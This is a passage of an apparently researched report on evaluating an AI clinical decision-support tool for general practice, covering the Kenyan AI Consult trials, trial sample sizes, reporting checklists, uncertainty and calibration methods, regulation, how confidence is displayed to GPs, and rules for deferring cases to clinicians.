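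The second death shows an ethical problem with shadow deployment. If nobody reads the hidden output until the study ends, a correct warning can't help the patient. A supplier could have a doctor read the most serious alerts on the same day and call the clinic if necessary, but this would make the comparison less clean.

The benefit may also be smaller than it appears. The reviewers saw only the notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Two reviewers of the same visit often disagreed on whether it contained an error (their agreement beyond chance on treatment errors was only 0.22 out of 1). The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. If the invented GP tool had the same effect, visits would take about 57 more hours a week in total.

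OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and selected the reviewers. Ten of the 18 authors worked for Penda and seven for OpenAI. Hiding the groups from the reviewers protects against some bias, but the result needed an independent test because it was so useful to OpenAI.

Patients reported little difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool's help and 4.3% of those treated without it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Patients' reactions can also be misleading, because 7.9% of those who received inappropriate drugs sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones.

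### The randomised trial in Kenya

A larger group of researchers then ran a trial at Penda with patient outcomes as its main measure. The Gates Foundation funded the trial and PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report results for 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, whom the researchers randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult.

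The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

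WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. The direction probably changed after adjustment because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and only 401 to the other.

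Reviewers again preferred the care given with the tool. Six Kenyan family physicians assessed 2,000 visits. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with AI Consult, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Correct antibiotic use didn't differ clearly between the groups.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 4.2% of them as somewhat or clearly unsafe. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. In 71.6% of cases, the panel considered the clinician's response unjustified, a problem that better advice would have done little to fix.

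The independent reviewers attributed no serious adverse events to the tool. By the rule of three from the previous section, zero events in 4,693 patients is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 1,600. At that rate, the invented GP tool could cause about 33 serious events a year. Agweyu and colleagues call the trial tool safe in their abstract, but they also warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm.

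The trial may have understated the tool's effect. Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, and the researchers offered no extra incentives to use the tool. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended. Unless Penda kept the same groups, some clinicians in the control group had just spent weeks learning from AI Consult.

### How many patients a trial needs

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between outcomes that researchers can clearly attribute to a model and outcomes that matter more to patients, such as death. This choice strongly affects how many patients a trial needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference *d* between two proportions that average *p*, each group needs about 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² patients, so detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many patients.

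Patients of the same clinician also tend to have similar results, so each adds less information than an independent patient would. The Kenyan researchers allowed for this by multiplying their sample size by 1.5. The figures in the table include the same multiplier and are applied to the invented tool, with its 1,000 consultations a week.

| Outcome | Change to detect | Consultations needed | Time for the invented tool |
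|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic error, rated by reviewers | 35% to 29% | 2,900 | 3 weeks |
| Treatment failure | 2% to 1% | 7,100 | 7 weeks |
| Treatment failure | 2% to 1.75% | 141,000 | 2.7 years |

The Kenyan trial was designed to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, and its target of 9,000 visits included an allowance for patients lost to follow-up. Halving the failure rate was an optimistic goal for a tool that only advises. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The team decided not to extend the trial.

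A study that measures rated errors needs far fewer patients, but someone has to review all 2,900 notes. A language model could review them faster, but in Korom and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 estimated a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, while physicians found 12.7%. GPT-4.1 may have favoured notes that a similar model had helped to correct.

### What study reports should state

Three checklists cover what researchers should report: DECIDE-AI for early studies in live care, CONSORT-AI for randomised trials, and TRIPOD-LLM for studies that develop or evaluate language models. None is legally binding, though a journal can require authors to follow one.

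The model's version and the dates of use are easy to get wrong. The Kenyan trial followed CONSORT-AI. Its report identifies the model as the "May 2025 release" of GPT-4o, but the first patients enrolled on 22 April 2025. Either the model changed during the trial or the label is a mistake, perhaps for May 2024, when OpenAI first released GPT-4o. A buyer therefore can't tell whether the result applies to the product on sale.

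When a vendor doesn't disclose a model's exact version, Patil and colleagues recommend that researchers report the vendor's version label, the exact dates of use and any changes the vendor announced, and keep a record of inputs and outputs. They also recommend reporting the prompts, the retrieval sources and the settings that control how much answers vary.

Other gaps concern how people use the tool. DECIDE-AI includes reporting items on how clinicians used the tool and whether anyone modified it during the study. CONSORT-AI includes items on the expertise users needed, how the output contributed to decisions, and what errors the tool made. Without the information covered by the two DECIDE-AI items, a reader of the Nairobi study would not know that Penda adjusted the tool during the first month or that the benefit grew after the coaching.

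### Whether a randomised trial should come first

Patil and colleagues note that much of the published evidence comes from single sites or from vendors, and they want randomised trials of high-risk tools where feasible. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that a decision to deploy requires evidence from patients who arrive with unclear problems and incomplete stories. They are writing about autonomous AI, but many GP patients also arrive this way.

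One argument for limited release with monitoring is that a trial large enough to detect a modest effect on patients could take years, and the supplier might replace the model before the trial ended. The Kenyan results, for example, appeared in June 2026 for a model first released in 2024. Waiting can also harm patients. If the reduction that Korom and colleagues found is real, using AI Consult for all of Penda's visits would prevent about 29,000 treatment errors a year.

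But release with monitoring protects patients only if somebody looks for harm quickly and has something to compare it with. Penda's clinicians used the first version of AI Consult in 36,670 consultations over three months, and the panel that found the harmful advice began work the following year. If the 7.8% rate applied to all of them, about 2,900 consultations included harmful advice.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because a limited release can be randomised. The supplier of the hypothetical tool could give it to a random half of the GPs first, have outside reviewers rate harmful decisions in both groups, and let an independent board stop the release. The Kenyan trial had such a board, which reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients. This comparison would take weeks, and it seems a reasonable minimum before wide use of any tool that names drugs. Requiring proof of fewer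 deaths is unrealistic in general practice, because deaths soon after a visit are rare. Even a very large trial would not settle the matter for long, since its result would apply only to the version that the clinicians used.

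## Estimating and showing the tool's uncertainty

About 50 of the hypothetical GP tool's 1,000 weekly answers are wrong, and on the screen they look just like the other 950. The supplier doesn't know which answers are wrong, but it can estimate how uncertain each one is and show the GP that estimate.

### Three reasons to doubt an answer

Sometimes the tool lacks a fact about the patient. For the 72-year-old woman with a new headache, the GP could have resolved the doubt by asking about jaw pain and eyesight.

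Sometimes medicine has no settled answer. Suppose a healthy man of 78 asks whether to start a statin to prevent a first heart attack. Few trials have included people of his age, and guidelines differ. A longer clinical note or a better model would not settle the question, so the GP has to explain the disagreement and find out what the patient wants.

Sometimes the note is complete and the guidelines agree, but the model is still wrong. It might recommend the standard dose of a drug for a patient whose kidneys need a lower one. In that case the GP should look up the dose.

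A figure such as "70% confident" combines different kinds of uncertainty, so a GP can't tell whether to ask the patient for more information, discuss the options or check a drug reference. Most methods of estimating uncertainty are also weakest at detecting missing information, because a model can give the same wrong answer to an incomplete note every time and so appear certain.

### What makes a confidence score useful

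Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, define in the standard way. A tester groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

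ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in group *b*, and *N* is the total. In an invented example, a tool gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 75% are right. It gives another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 55% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10.

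The smaller gap may be due to chance. If 55 of 100 answers are right, the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 65%, which includes the stated 60%. A supplier needs many more than 100 cases to check calibration.

A useless score can also have a calibration error of zero. In the example, 130 of the 200 answers were right, so a tool that displayed 65% beside every answer would be perfectly calibrated. The invented GP tool would be too if it displayed 95% beside each of its thousand weekly answers.

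Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, usually with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Uninformative scores have an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ones have an AUROC of 1. The confidence scores for the 200 answers in the example have an AUROC of 0.61, which is poor.

Calibration is easier to repair than discrimination. A supplier that knows answers shown with 90% confidence are right 75% of the time can display 75% instead. But this doesn't help users tell which of those answers are wrong, and the correction may stop working when the patients or the model change.

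### Getting an estimate out of the model

To produce any answer, the model already computes a probability for each token, or fragment of a word. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole phrase. Suppose that for the woman with the headache, the model gives "tension headache" a probability of 0.40, "giant cell arteritis" 0.30 and "temporal arteritis" 0.25 (invented figures). Tension headache is the most probable phrase, but the other two are names for the same disease, which could blind her. Their combined probability is 0.55, so that disease is the more probable diagnosis.

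Tang and Chen (2026) point out in *OmniMed-Jev* that the probability of a string of text is not directly the probability of the decision it expresses. A supplier can better estimate the probability of a diagnosis by giving the model a fixed list of diagnoses. For each name on the list, the software adds up the logarithms of its token probabilities, converts the sum back to a probability, and divides by the total for all the names. Long names are still at a disadvantage, since every extra token multiplies the result by a number below one. The method also fails if the right diagnosis isn't on the list, and some companies don't let customers see their models' token probabilities.

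Software can prompt any language model to rate its confidence in an answer from 0 to 100, then copy the number from the reply. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of the answer, so it is not guaranteed to reflect the model's error rate.

A supplier can instead run the same note several times and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten runs give tension headache, the score is 70%. Ten runs use roughly ten times as much computing as one, and the software has to match answers that mean the same thing but are worded differently.

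Semantic entropy deals with the wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) set out the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, building on a conference paper that three of them had published a year earlier. It has four steps:

1. The software collects several answers to the same question, for example ten.
2. A language model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. "Giant cell arteritis" and "temporal arteritis" go together.
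3. The software works out each group's share of the answers, *p*. In its fuller form, the method weights the answers by their token probabilities.
4. It computes the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they scatter.

If six answers mean arteritis, three mean tension headache and one means migraine, the entropy is about 0.90. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30.

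Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on general knowledge, biomedical and arithmetic questions. Across 30 combinations of model and task, its average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. They say it detects arbitrary errors, which change from run to run, but not errors that a model makes consistently. This is a serious gap for clinical use, because if all ten answers about the man with anaemia recommend iron tablets and leave out the bowel investigation, the entropy is zero and the method does not flag the error.

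A separate verifier, which may be another language model or a set of rules, can catch some consistent errors because it doesn't rely on the first model's uncertainty. Ali and colleagues built a rule-based verifier for software that sorts orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories. It accepts an answer only if the software's confidence is above a threshold, the symptoms in the note support the category, and the language of the note raises no concern. On 5,000 notes, 84.4% of the accepted answers were right. The paper's figures imply that only about 38% of the rejected answers were.

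That was a narrow task, and the test used past records. A verifier for free-text treatment advice has far more to check, and a second language model may make the same mistakes as the first.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a score of any quality into a list of diagnoses with a stated error rate. The supplier needs a set of past cases for which doctors have established the right diagnosis. For an invented example with 99 such cases and a 10% error target, the procedure is:

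1. For each case, the software computes how badly the model did on the right diagnosis. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave it, so a right diagnosis with a probability of 0.8 scores 0.2.
2. The supplier sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. The cut-off is the score at position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90, so it is the 90th smallest.
4. For a new patient, the tool lists every diagnosis whose score is at or below the cut-off.

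If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places it is no larger than the cut-off, so the list contains the right diagnosis with 90% probability. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model will produce long lists.

The 90% is an average over all patients, so some can have a much lower chance of getting a list with the right diagnosis. Suppose 900 of the week's 1,000 patients have common conditions and the list is right for 95% of them, while the other 100 have unusual conditions and the list is right for 45%. That makes 855 + 45 = 900 correct lists, or 90%. The woman with giant cell arteritis belongs to the smaller group, so the guarantee is of little use to her. A supplier can set a separate cut-off for each group it can identify beforehand,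 but it can't group patients by a diagnosis that nobody has made yet.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 cases the supplier might have drawn. For any one set, the long-run figure will usually lie between about 83% and 95%. More cases would narrow this range.

The guarantee fails when the new patients differ from the calibration cases. If the 99 notes came from a practice with mostly young patients, a practice beside a retirement home can't rely on the result. The same problem arises if the calibration notes were more complete than real ones. The method also needs a finite list of options. Tang and Chen leave free-form reports out of their system because unlimited text has no set of candidates to score. The supplier of the invented tool could apply conformal prediction to the diagnosis, but not easily to a treatment plan written in sentences.

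### Measurements on medical tasks

Language models have been poor at judging their own confidence on medical questions. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues gave 12 models 1,965 multiple-choice questions in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025). GPT-4o was right 74% of the time with an average confidence of 63%, while Qwen2-7B, a much smaller model, was right 46% of the time with an average confidence of 76%. Every model was almost as confident when wrong as when right. The largest difference was 5.4 percentage points, for GPT-4o.

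Token probabilities did better on a similar test. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) used 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 56.5% | 0.52 | 0.71 |

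In these exams, however, the answer is a single letter. *Large language model uncertainty proxies* (Savage, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on open-ended patient cases and found that agreement between repeated answers worked better than token probabilities. The best version had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79 but was poorly calibrated. A version in which GPT judged whether the answers agreed had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74 and was well calibrated. The two results are compatible because a free-text diagnosis, unlike an exam answer, can be worded in many ways. The second study is closer to the invented tool's work.

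Uncertainty is even harder to estimate with real patient data. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) asked Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B to estimate the probability of sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure from 660 patients' records. The models' stated confidence and token probabilities both did worse than a conventional statistical model that the researchers trained on the same kind of data.

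Models also fail to notice when crucial information is missing. In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on exam questions altered so that some had no correct option. The models generally kept giving confident answers. This fits the results of the simulated headache consultations with missing history.

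Part of the overconfidence seems to come from the training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. OpenAI reported in 2023 that this training raised GPT-4's calibration error from 0.007 to 0.074 on part of a general knowledge exam. Tang and Chen attribute overconfidence in medical models both to this training and to expressing every decision as text.

The researchers tested the second explanation by training two versions of a medical model with 2.5 billion parameters on the same images. One version wrote its answers, and the other returned a probability for each option on a list. The second version's calibration error was up to ten times smaller, and its accuracy was about the same (69% against 65% on classifying images, with classes weighted equally). The version that wrote its answers did better only at counting blood cells. The tests had 200 cases or fewer per type of task, and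 the researchers chose the tasks themselves. They also acknowledge that the second version had an extra component and learned from more detailed labels, so the list may not explain all of the improvement.

In *Large language models for ophthalmic examination understanding*, Wang, Lin and Yang (2026) reviewed 37 studies of general-purpose models in eye care and listed calibration among the properties for which evidence is still limited. The models in the 2025 studies are also out of date. Newer ones may be better calibrated, but the supplier would have to measure the calibration of its own finished tool to find out.

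### What suppliers have to disclose

The FDA's nonbinding advice on criterion 4 is the most specific American text on uncertainty about an individual patient. The agency recommends showing the clinician "relevant patient-specific information and other knowns/unknowns for consideration".

In two of the FDA's worked examples, the software discloses limitations in the patient's data. Software that lists treatments for kidney failure "indicates whether any expected input medical information from the medical record was missing". Software that tracks the daily steps of patients with chronic lung disease reports how many days have no data and whether the counts vary a lot. The FDA does not ask for a percentage to express the software's uncertainty, and its recommendations on model performance concern groups of patients rather than individual answers.

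The law requires software that is a device to have labelling with adequate directions for use. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which was still a draft in July 2026, recommends how to meet this requirement. The FDA recommends that the labelling explain "what the model output means and how it is intended to be used". If missing inputs can prevent the device from producing an output, the labelling should also explain how losing them affects performance. A supplier could put all this in a manual that GPs don't open during consultations, although the FDA notes that manufacturers can also show risk information on the screen when a user needs it.

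The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 goes further but creates no duties. According to Innolitics, one proposed benchmark would treat false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure. That would cover the statin question, where a firm "yes" is wrong even if many doctors would prescribe the drug. National Law Review describes the proposal as testing whether a device "explains uncertainty". RAPS reports that members of an FDA advisory committee on generative AI had earlier wanted companies to submit uncertainty estimates for both the data and the model, though these would inform the FDA's reviewers, not the GP.

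European law is binding but less specific about individual answers. Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation requires diagnostic devices to be sufficiently accurate and manufacturers to indicate "the limits of accuracy". A manufacturer can satisfy this with one set of figures for the whole product. Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". It does not mention a confidence score for each answer, though one could argue that nobody can interpret a diagnosis without knowing how reliable it is. Article 13 is due to apply to medical devices from August 2028.

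Wang and colleagues, hospital eye clinicians who study these tools, go further than the rules and want recommendations to include "confidence or deferral mechanisms when inputs are incomplete, conflicting, or outside the validated scope". Suppliers do not have to follow this advice. Under the current rules, the invented tool could give every answer in the same confident tone and still comply, as long as its documentation described its overall accuracy and the tool alerted the GP to missing data.

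### How people respond to different displays

The supplier could present the same doubt about the headache in several ways. The wording and figures here are invented.

| Format | What the GP sees |
|---|---|
| Percentage | Tension headache: 75% |
| Verbal label | Tension headache: likely |
| Range | Tension headache: 60–85% |
| List of options | Tension headache, migraine or giant cell arteritis |
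| Missing facts | Tension headache. Not recorded: jaw pain, eyesight |

Few of the relevant experiments involved doctors and a language model. Most used image software or members of the public, so they are indirect evidence of how a GP would interpret the tool's answer.

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 302 people from 41 countries, mostly doctors, diagnosed skin lesions. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when the software showed a probability for each of seven diagnoses. A single probability that the lesion was malignant brought no comparable gain, perhaps because it gave them nothing to compare. Even experts did worse when the researchers made the software's probabilities misleading.

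Doctors often misjudge probabilities on their own. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 American practitioners. Their median estimate of the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram was 50%, when the evidence supported 3% to 9%. A correct percentage from a tool might therefore help, but some doctors will find it implausible and ignore it.

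A confidence score can also change how much people trust a tool without improving their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had members of the public predict people's incomes with the help of software. Participants rightly relied on the software more when its confidence was high, but their final accuracy did not improve. One explanation is that they knew too little to do better when its confidence was low. A GP has more to contribute, at least when the uncertainty is about something the patient can answer.

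Words are easier to read than numbers, but people disagree about what they mean. EU rules define a "common" side effect as one that affects between 1% and 10% of patients. Ziegler, Hadlak and colleagues (2013) surveyed German doctors, pharmacists and lawyers for *Comprehension of the Description of Side Effects in Drug Information Leaflets*, and most respondents assigned much higher frequencies to such terms. If the hypothetical tool wrote "likely", one GP might take it to mean 55% and another 90%.

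An expression of doubt can make people more careful. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 members of the public answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person doubt, participants agreed with them less and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. A supplier could not rely on this effect for long if every answer carried the phrase, because GPs would stop reading it.

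Suppliers may worry that ranges will make users distrust the tool. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on a similar question, with 5,780 participants. Readers who saw a numerical range around a statistic noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure only slightly less. Vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust more. But a range around a probability is harder to understand than one around an unemployment rate, and it's not obvious what a GP should do differently on seeing 60–85% instead of 75%.

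A list of possible diagnoses avoids this difficulty. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) report a randomised trial with members of the public. Participants were more accurate with conformal lists, which get longer when the model is less certain, than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. For the headache, a list that included giant cell arteritis could prompt the GP to ask about jaw pain.

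Naming the missing facts is the most direct way to prompt that question, but it has the least experimental support. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, built a sepsis tool that shows how uncertain its prediction is and suggests which laboratory tests would reduce the uncertainty. Six clinicians tried the prototype and responded well, but their opinions can't show whether patients would benefit. A supplier would also have to limit the list of missing facts, because almost every GP note omits dozens and a warning about all of them would be useless.

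### Whether a number lends false authority

Some people object to showing any number, because "87%" looks like a measurement even when the model only generated it as text. A busy GP may take a high figure as a reason not to check the answer. This risk remains even when the score is well calibrated. Suppose the invented tool marks 800 of its 1,000 weekly answers as high confidence, and 97% of those are right. The remaining 24 are wrong, which is almost half of the tool's 50 wrong answers a week. GPs who checked only the other 200 answers would miss all 24.

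Even without a confidence score, fluent text suggests certainty. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Changing the wording to match the model's internal confidence helped people judge the answers' accuracy better. If the supplier doesn't provide a tested signal of uncertainty, users are left to judge it from the model's prose style.

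The objection is decisive against a percentage that the supplier has copied from the model's own reply, because those figures separate right answers from wrong ones so poorly. It is weaker against a figure based on test results. A GP who reads "In tests on similar notes, 75 of 100 answers like this were right" can see where the number comes from and that one answer in four was wrong. A supplier without such results should name the missing facts instead of showing a number.

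The supplier should test the confidence display with GPs before launch and include wrong answers shown with high confidence. If GPs accept more of those answers than they would with no score, the display is doing harm, even if the scores are well calibrated.

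## Designing when and how the tool defers to a clinician

A GP who sees that an answer is uncertain still sees the answer, so the supplier may sometimes prefer the tool to give none. Abstention means the tool declines to answer. Deferral means it also passes the decision to a clinician by a defined route, so that a particular person knows the case is theirs. Coverage is the share of cases the tool still answers.

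American device law, British device law and the EU's AI Act do not specifically require a tool to defer to a clinician. The FDA has proposed benchmarks for recognising emergencies and staying within scope, but they are not binding. A supplier is more likely to add deferral because its hazard analysis found a risk that needed a control. If the safety case relies on deferral, the supplier has to show that the tool defers the right cases and that clinicians handle them better than the tool would have.

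### What triggers a deferral

The table shows how the invented GP tool might decide.

| Trigger | Example | How the software detects it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-flag symptom | The note mentions sudden weakness in one arm | Fixed rules that search the note | The GP gets a message at once |
| Case outside the intended use | The patient is nine | The age in the record | The GP decides without the tool |
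| Missing data | The dose depends on kidney function, and the record has no recent result | A list of facts that each drug or complaint requires | The tool asks for the fact, then answers or defers |
| Low confidence | Repeated runs give three different diagnoses | A confidence estimate below a set threshold | The GP decides, or asks a colleague |

The software should check for red flags first, so that a child with signs of meningitis triggers the emergency message rather than a notice that the tool is for adults.

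The checks for red flags and intended use shouldn't depend on the model's confidence, because a model can be confident about a kind of patient it was never tested on. Fixed rules can also catch mistakes the model makes every time, which confidence estimates tend to miss. A rule that flags unexplained iron deficiency in men over 50 would stop the answer that left out the bowel investigation, and a rule for new headaches after 50 would flag the case of the 72-year-old woman with giant cell arteritis. But most new headaches at that age have harmless causes, so each such rule also adds unnecessary deferrals.

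Red-flag rules raise a legal problem in the United States, because a message such as "possible stroke" might count as support for a time-critical decision and make the software a medical device. A neutral message, such as "this note is outside the tool's use", carries less of that risk but gives the GP less information.

### When deferring is worth the cost

Suppose the tool would be wrong about a case with probability *t*, and a clinician deciding without the tool would be wrong with probability *h*. An error costs *L*. A deferral costs *c*, which covers the clinician's time and the patient's wait. The expected costs are:

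- if the tool answers: *tL*
- if the tool defers: *hL* + *c*

Deferring is cheaper when *tL* > *hL* + *c*. Dividing by *L* and rearranging gives the rule:

*t* − *h* > *c* / *L*

The tool should defer when its chance of error exceeds the clinician's by more than the loss from a deferral divided by the loss from an error. For example, if clinicians are wrong 10% of the time, and the loss is 5 from a deferral and 100 from an error (all invented figures), the tool should defer any case on which its own chance of error is above 15%.

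Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can be in any unit. But somebody has to judge that an error is 20 times as bad as a deferral, because testing can't determine that. The ratio should also vary by hazard. If an error could kill the patient and the supplier sets its cost at 1,000, the threshold falls to 10.5%.

The hypothetical tool handles 1,000 cases a week and would be wrong on 50 if it answered them all. Suppose it answers 800, of which it gets 16 (2%) wrong, and defers the other 200, of which it would have got 34 (17%) wrong. If clinicians are wrong on 10% of the deferred cases, they make 20 errors, and the weekly total falls from 50 to 36. If they are wrong on 17%, the total stays at 50. Once the supplier counts each deferral as 5 and each error as 100, the 200 deferrals are equivalent to ten errors, and deferral stops being worthwhile when clinicians are wrong on 12% of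 the deferred cases.

The rule applies to each case, and the average of 17% can hide cases that the tool should have answered. In the table, the tool would be wrong on 24% of the 100 least certain cases, 10% of the next 100 and 4% of the next 200. Clinicians are wrong on 10% of the cases in each group.

| Cases deferred | Answers that are right | Tool's errors | Clinicians' errors | All errors | Total cost |
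|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 50 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 97.1% | 26 | 10 | 36 | 4,100 |
| 200 | 98.0% | 16 | 20 | 36 | 4,600 |
| 400 | 98.7% | 8 | 40 | 48 | 6,800 |

Deferring 100 cases prevents as many errors as deferring 200 and takes half as much of clinicians' time. Deferring 400 is worse than deferring none once clinicians' time is counted, even though the tool's remaining answers are then at their most accurate. A supplier that reports only the accuracy of the tool's answers can therefore improve that figure by deferring more cases, whether or not patients benefit. Buyers should also ask for coverage (the share of cases the tool answers) and the clinicians' error rate on deferred cases.

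These totals apply only if GPs follow every answer the tool gives. If they caught half of its wrong answers, 25 errors would remain without deferral. With 200 deferrals, 8 of the tool's errors would remain and clinicians would add 20, for a total of 28. Deferral would then add three errors overall, because GPs were already catching many of the errors it was meant to prevent. If a GP reads the tool's answers before acting, *t* should be the chance that the tool is wrong and the GP doesn't notice.

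The clinicians' error rate is the hardest number to estimate. If reviewers found 20 errors in a week's 200 deferred cases, the true rate could be from about 7% to 15%, a range that includes the break-even point of 12%. The average error rate across all consultations would probably be too low, because cases that are hard for software are often hard for people too.

### Selective prediction and learning to defer

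In selective prediction, software answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. The idea goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on classifiers that can reject a case. Researchers usually judge such a system by its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and by its accuracy on those cases. Raising the threshold improves accuracy but reduces coverage.

The verifier that Ali and colleagues recently built for multilingual orthopaedic notes used a confidence threshold of 0.60 and a language check, which caught notes such as a Hindi one written mostly in Latin letters. On 5,000 past notes, it let through the classifier's answers for 72.3% and sent the rest for review, including 861 that the classifier had got wrong and about 524 that it had got right. This reduced the number of wrong answers that went through from about 1,425 to 564.

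The classifier was wrong on 62% of the deferred notes, so the case for deferral looks strong by the rule above. Reviewers would do worse only if they were wrong on more than 62% of those notes. However, no reviewers took part. The paper illustrates the benefit by assuming that they would correct 70% of the errors, and it states that this figure has not been validated.

The baseline has a more serious problem. Without deferral, the classifier was right on 71.5% of the 5,000 notes, compared with 87.9% of the full test set from which the researchers say they drew them at random. Chance can't produce a gap that large in a sample of 5,000, and the researchers don't explain it. Deferral would presumably help less on notes where the classifier was as accurate as it was on the full set.

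The verifier also deferred more Punjabi notes than English ones (30% against 25%), and the Punjabi answers it let through were still slightly less accurate (83.2% against 85.4%). In a clinic, Punjabi speakers would wait for a reviewer more often, and the answers they got without review would be wrong slightly more often.

Selective prediction can fail if a model's confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether its answer is correct. Lechuga Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested it on models that identify several conditions at once from intensive care data, and report that performance can degrade substantially. This could happen, for example, if a model has high confidence in wrong answers about rare conditions and low confidence in correct answers about common ones, so that the software defers the correct answers to a clinician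 but not the wrong ones.

Even a well-calibrated threshold doesn't account for the clinician's accuracy. If the tool is wrong 30% of the time on some rare rash and GPs are wrong 40% of the time, selective prediction would defer the case to a GP who is more likely to be wrong. Learning to defer corrects this by using data on both the tool and the clinician. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple version. Software scored wildlife photographs from 0 to 1 for the presence of an animal and deferred any photograph whose score fell between two limits to human volunteers. The researchers tried every pair of limits on a grid and kept the pair that gave the highest combined accuracy of software and volunteers, subject to a cap on deferrals.

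The chosen setting deferred about 1% of photographs. The software was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept and would have been right on only 57.7% of those it deferred. More elaborate methods train the model to predict and to defer at the same time, so that training accounts for the mistakes people make.

The best-known medical example is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC works with an existing AI system without retraining it. It compares the system's scores and clinicians' decisions on past cases with the true diagnoses to learn for which scores the clinicians were more reliable. On past British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual double reading, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians.

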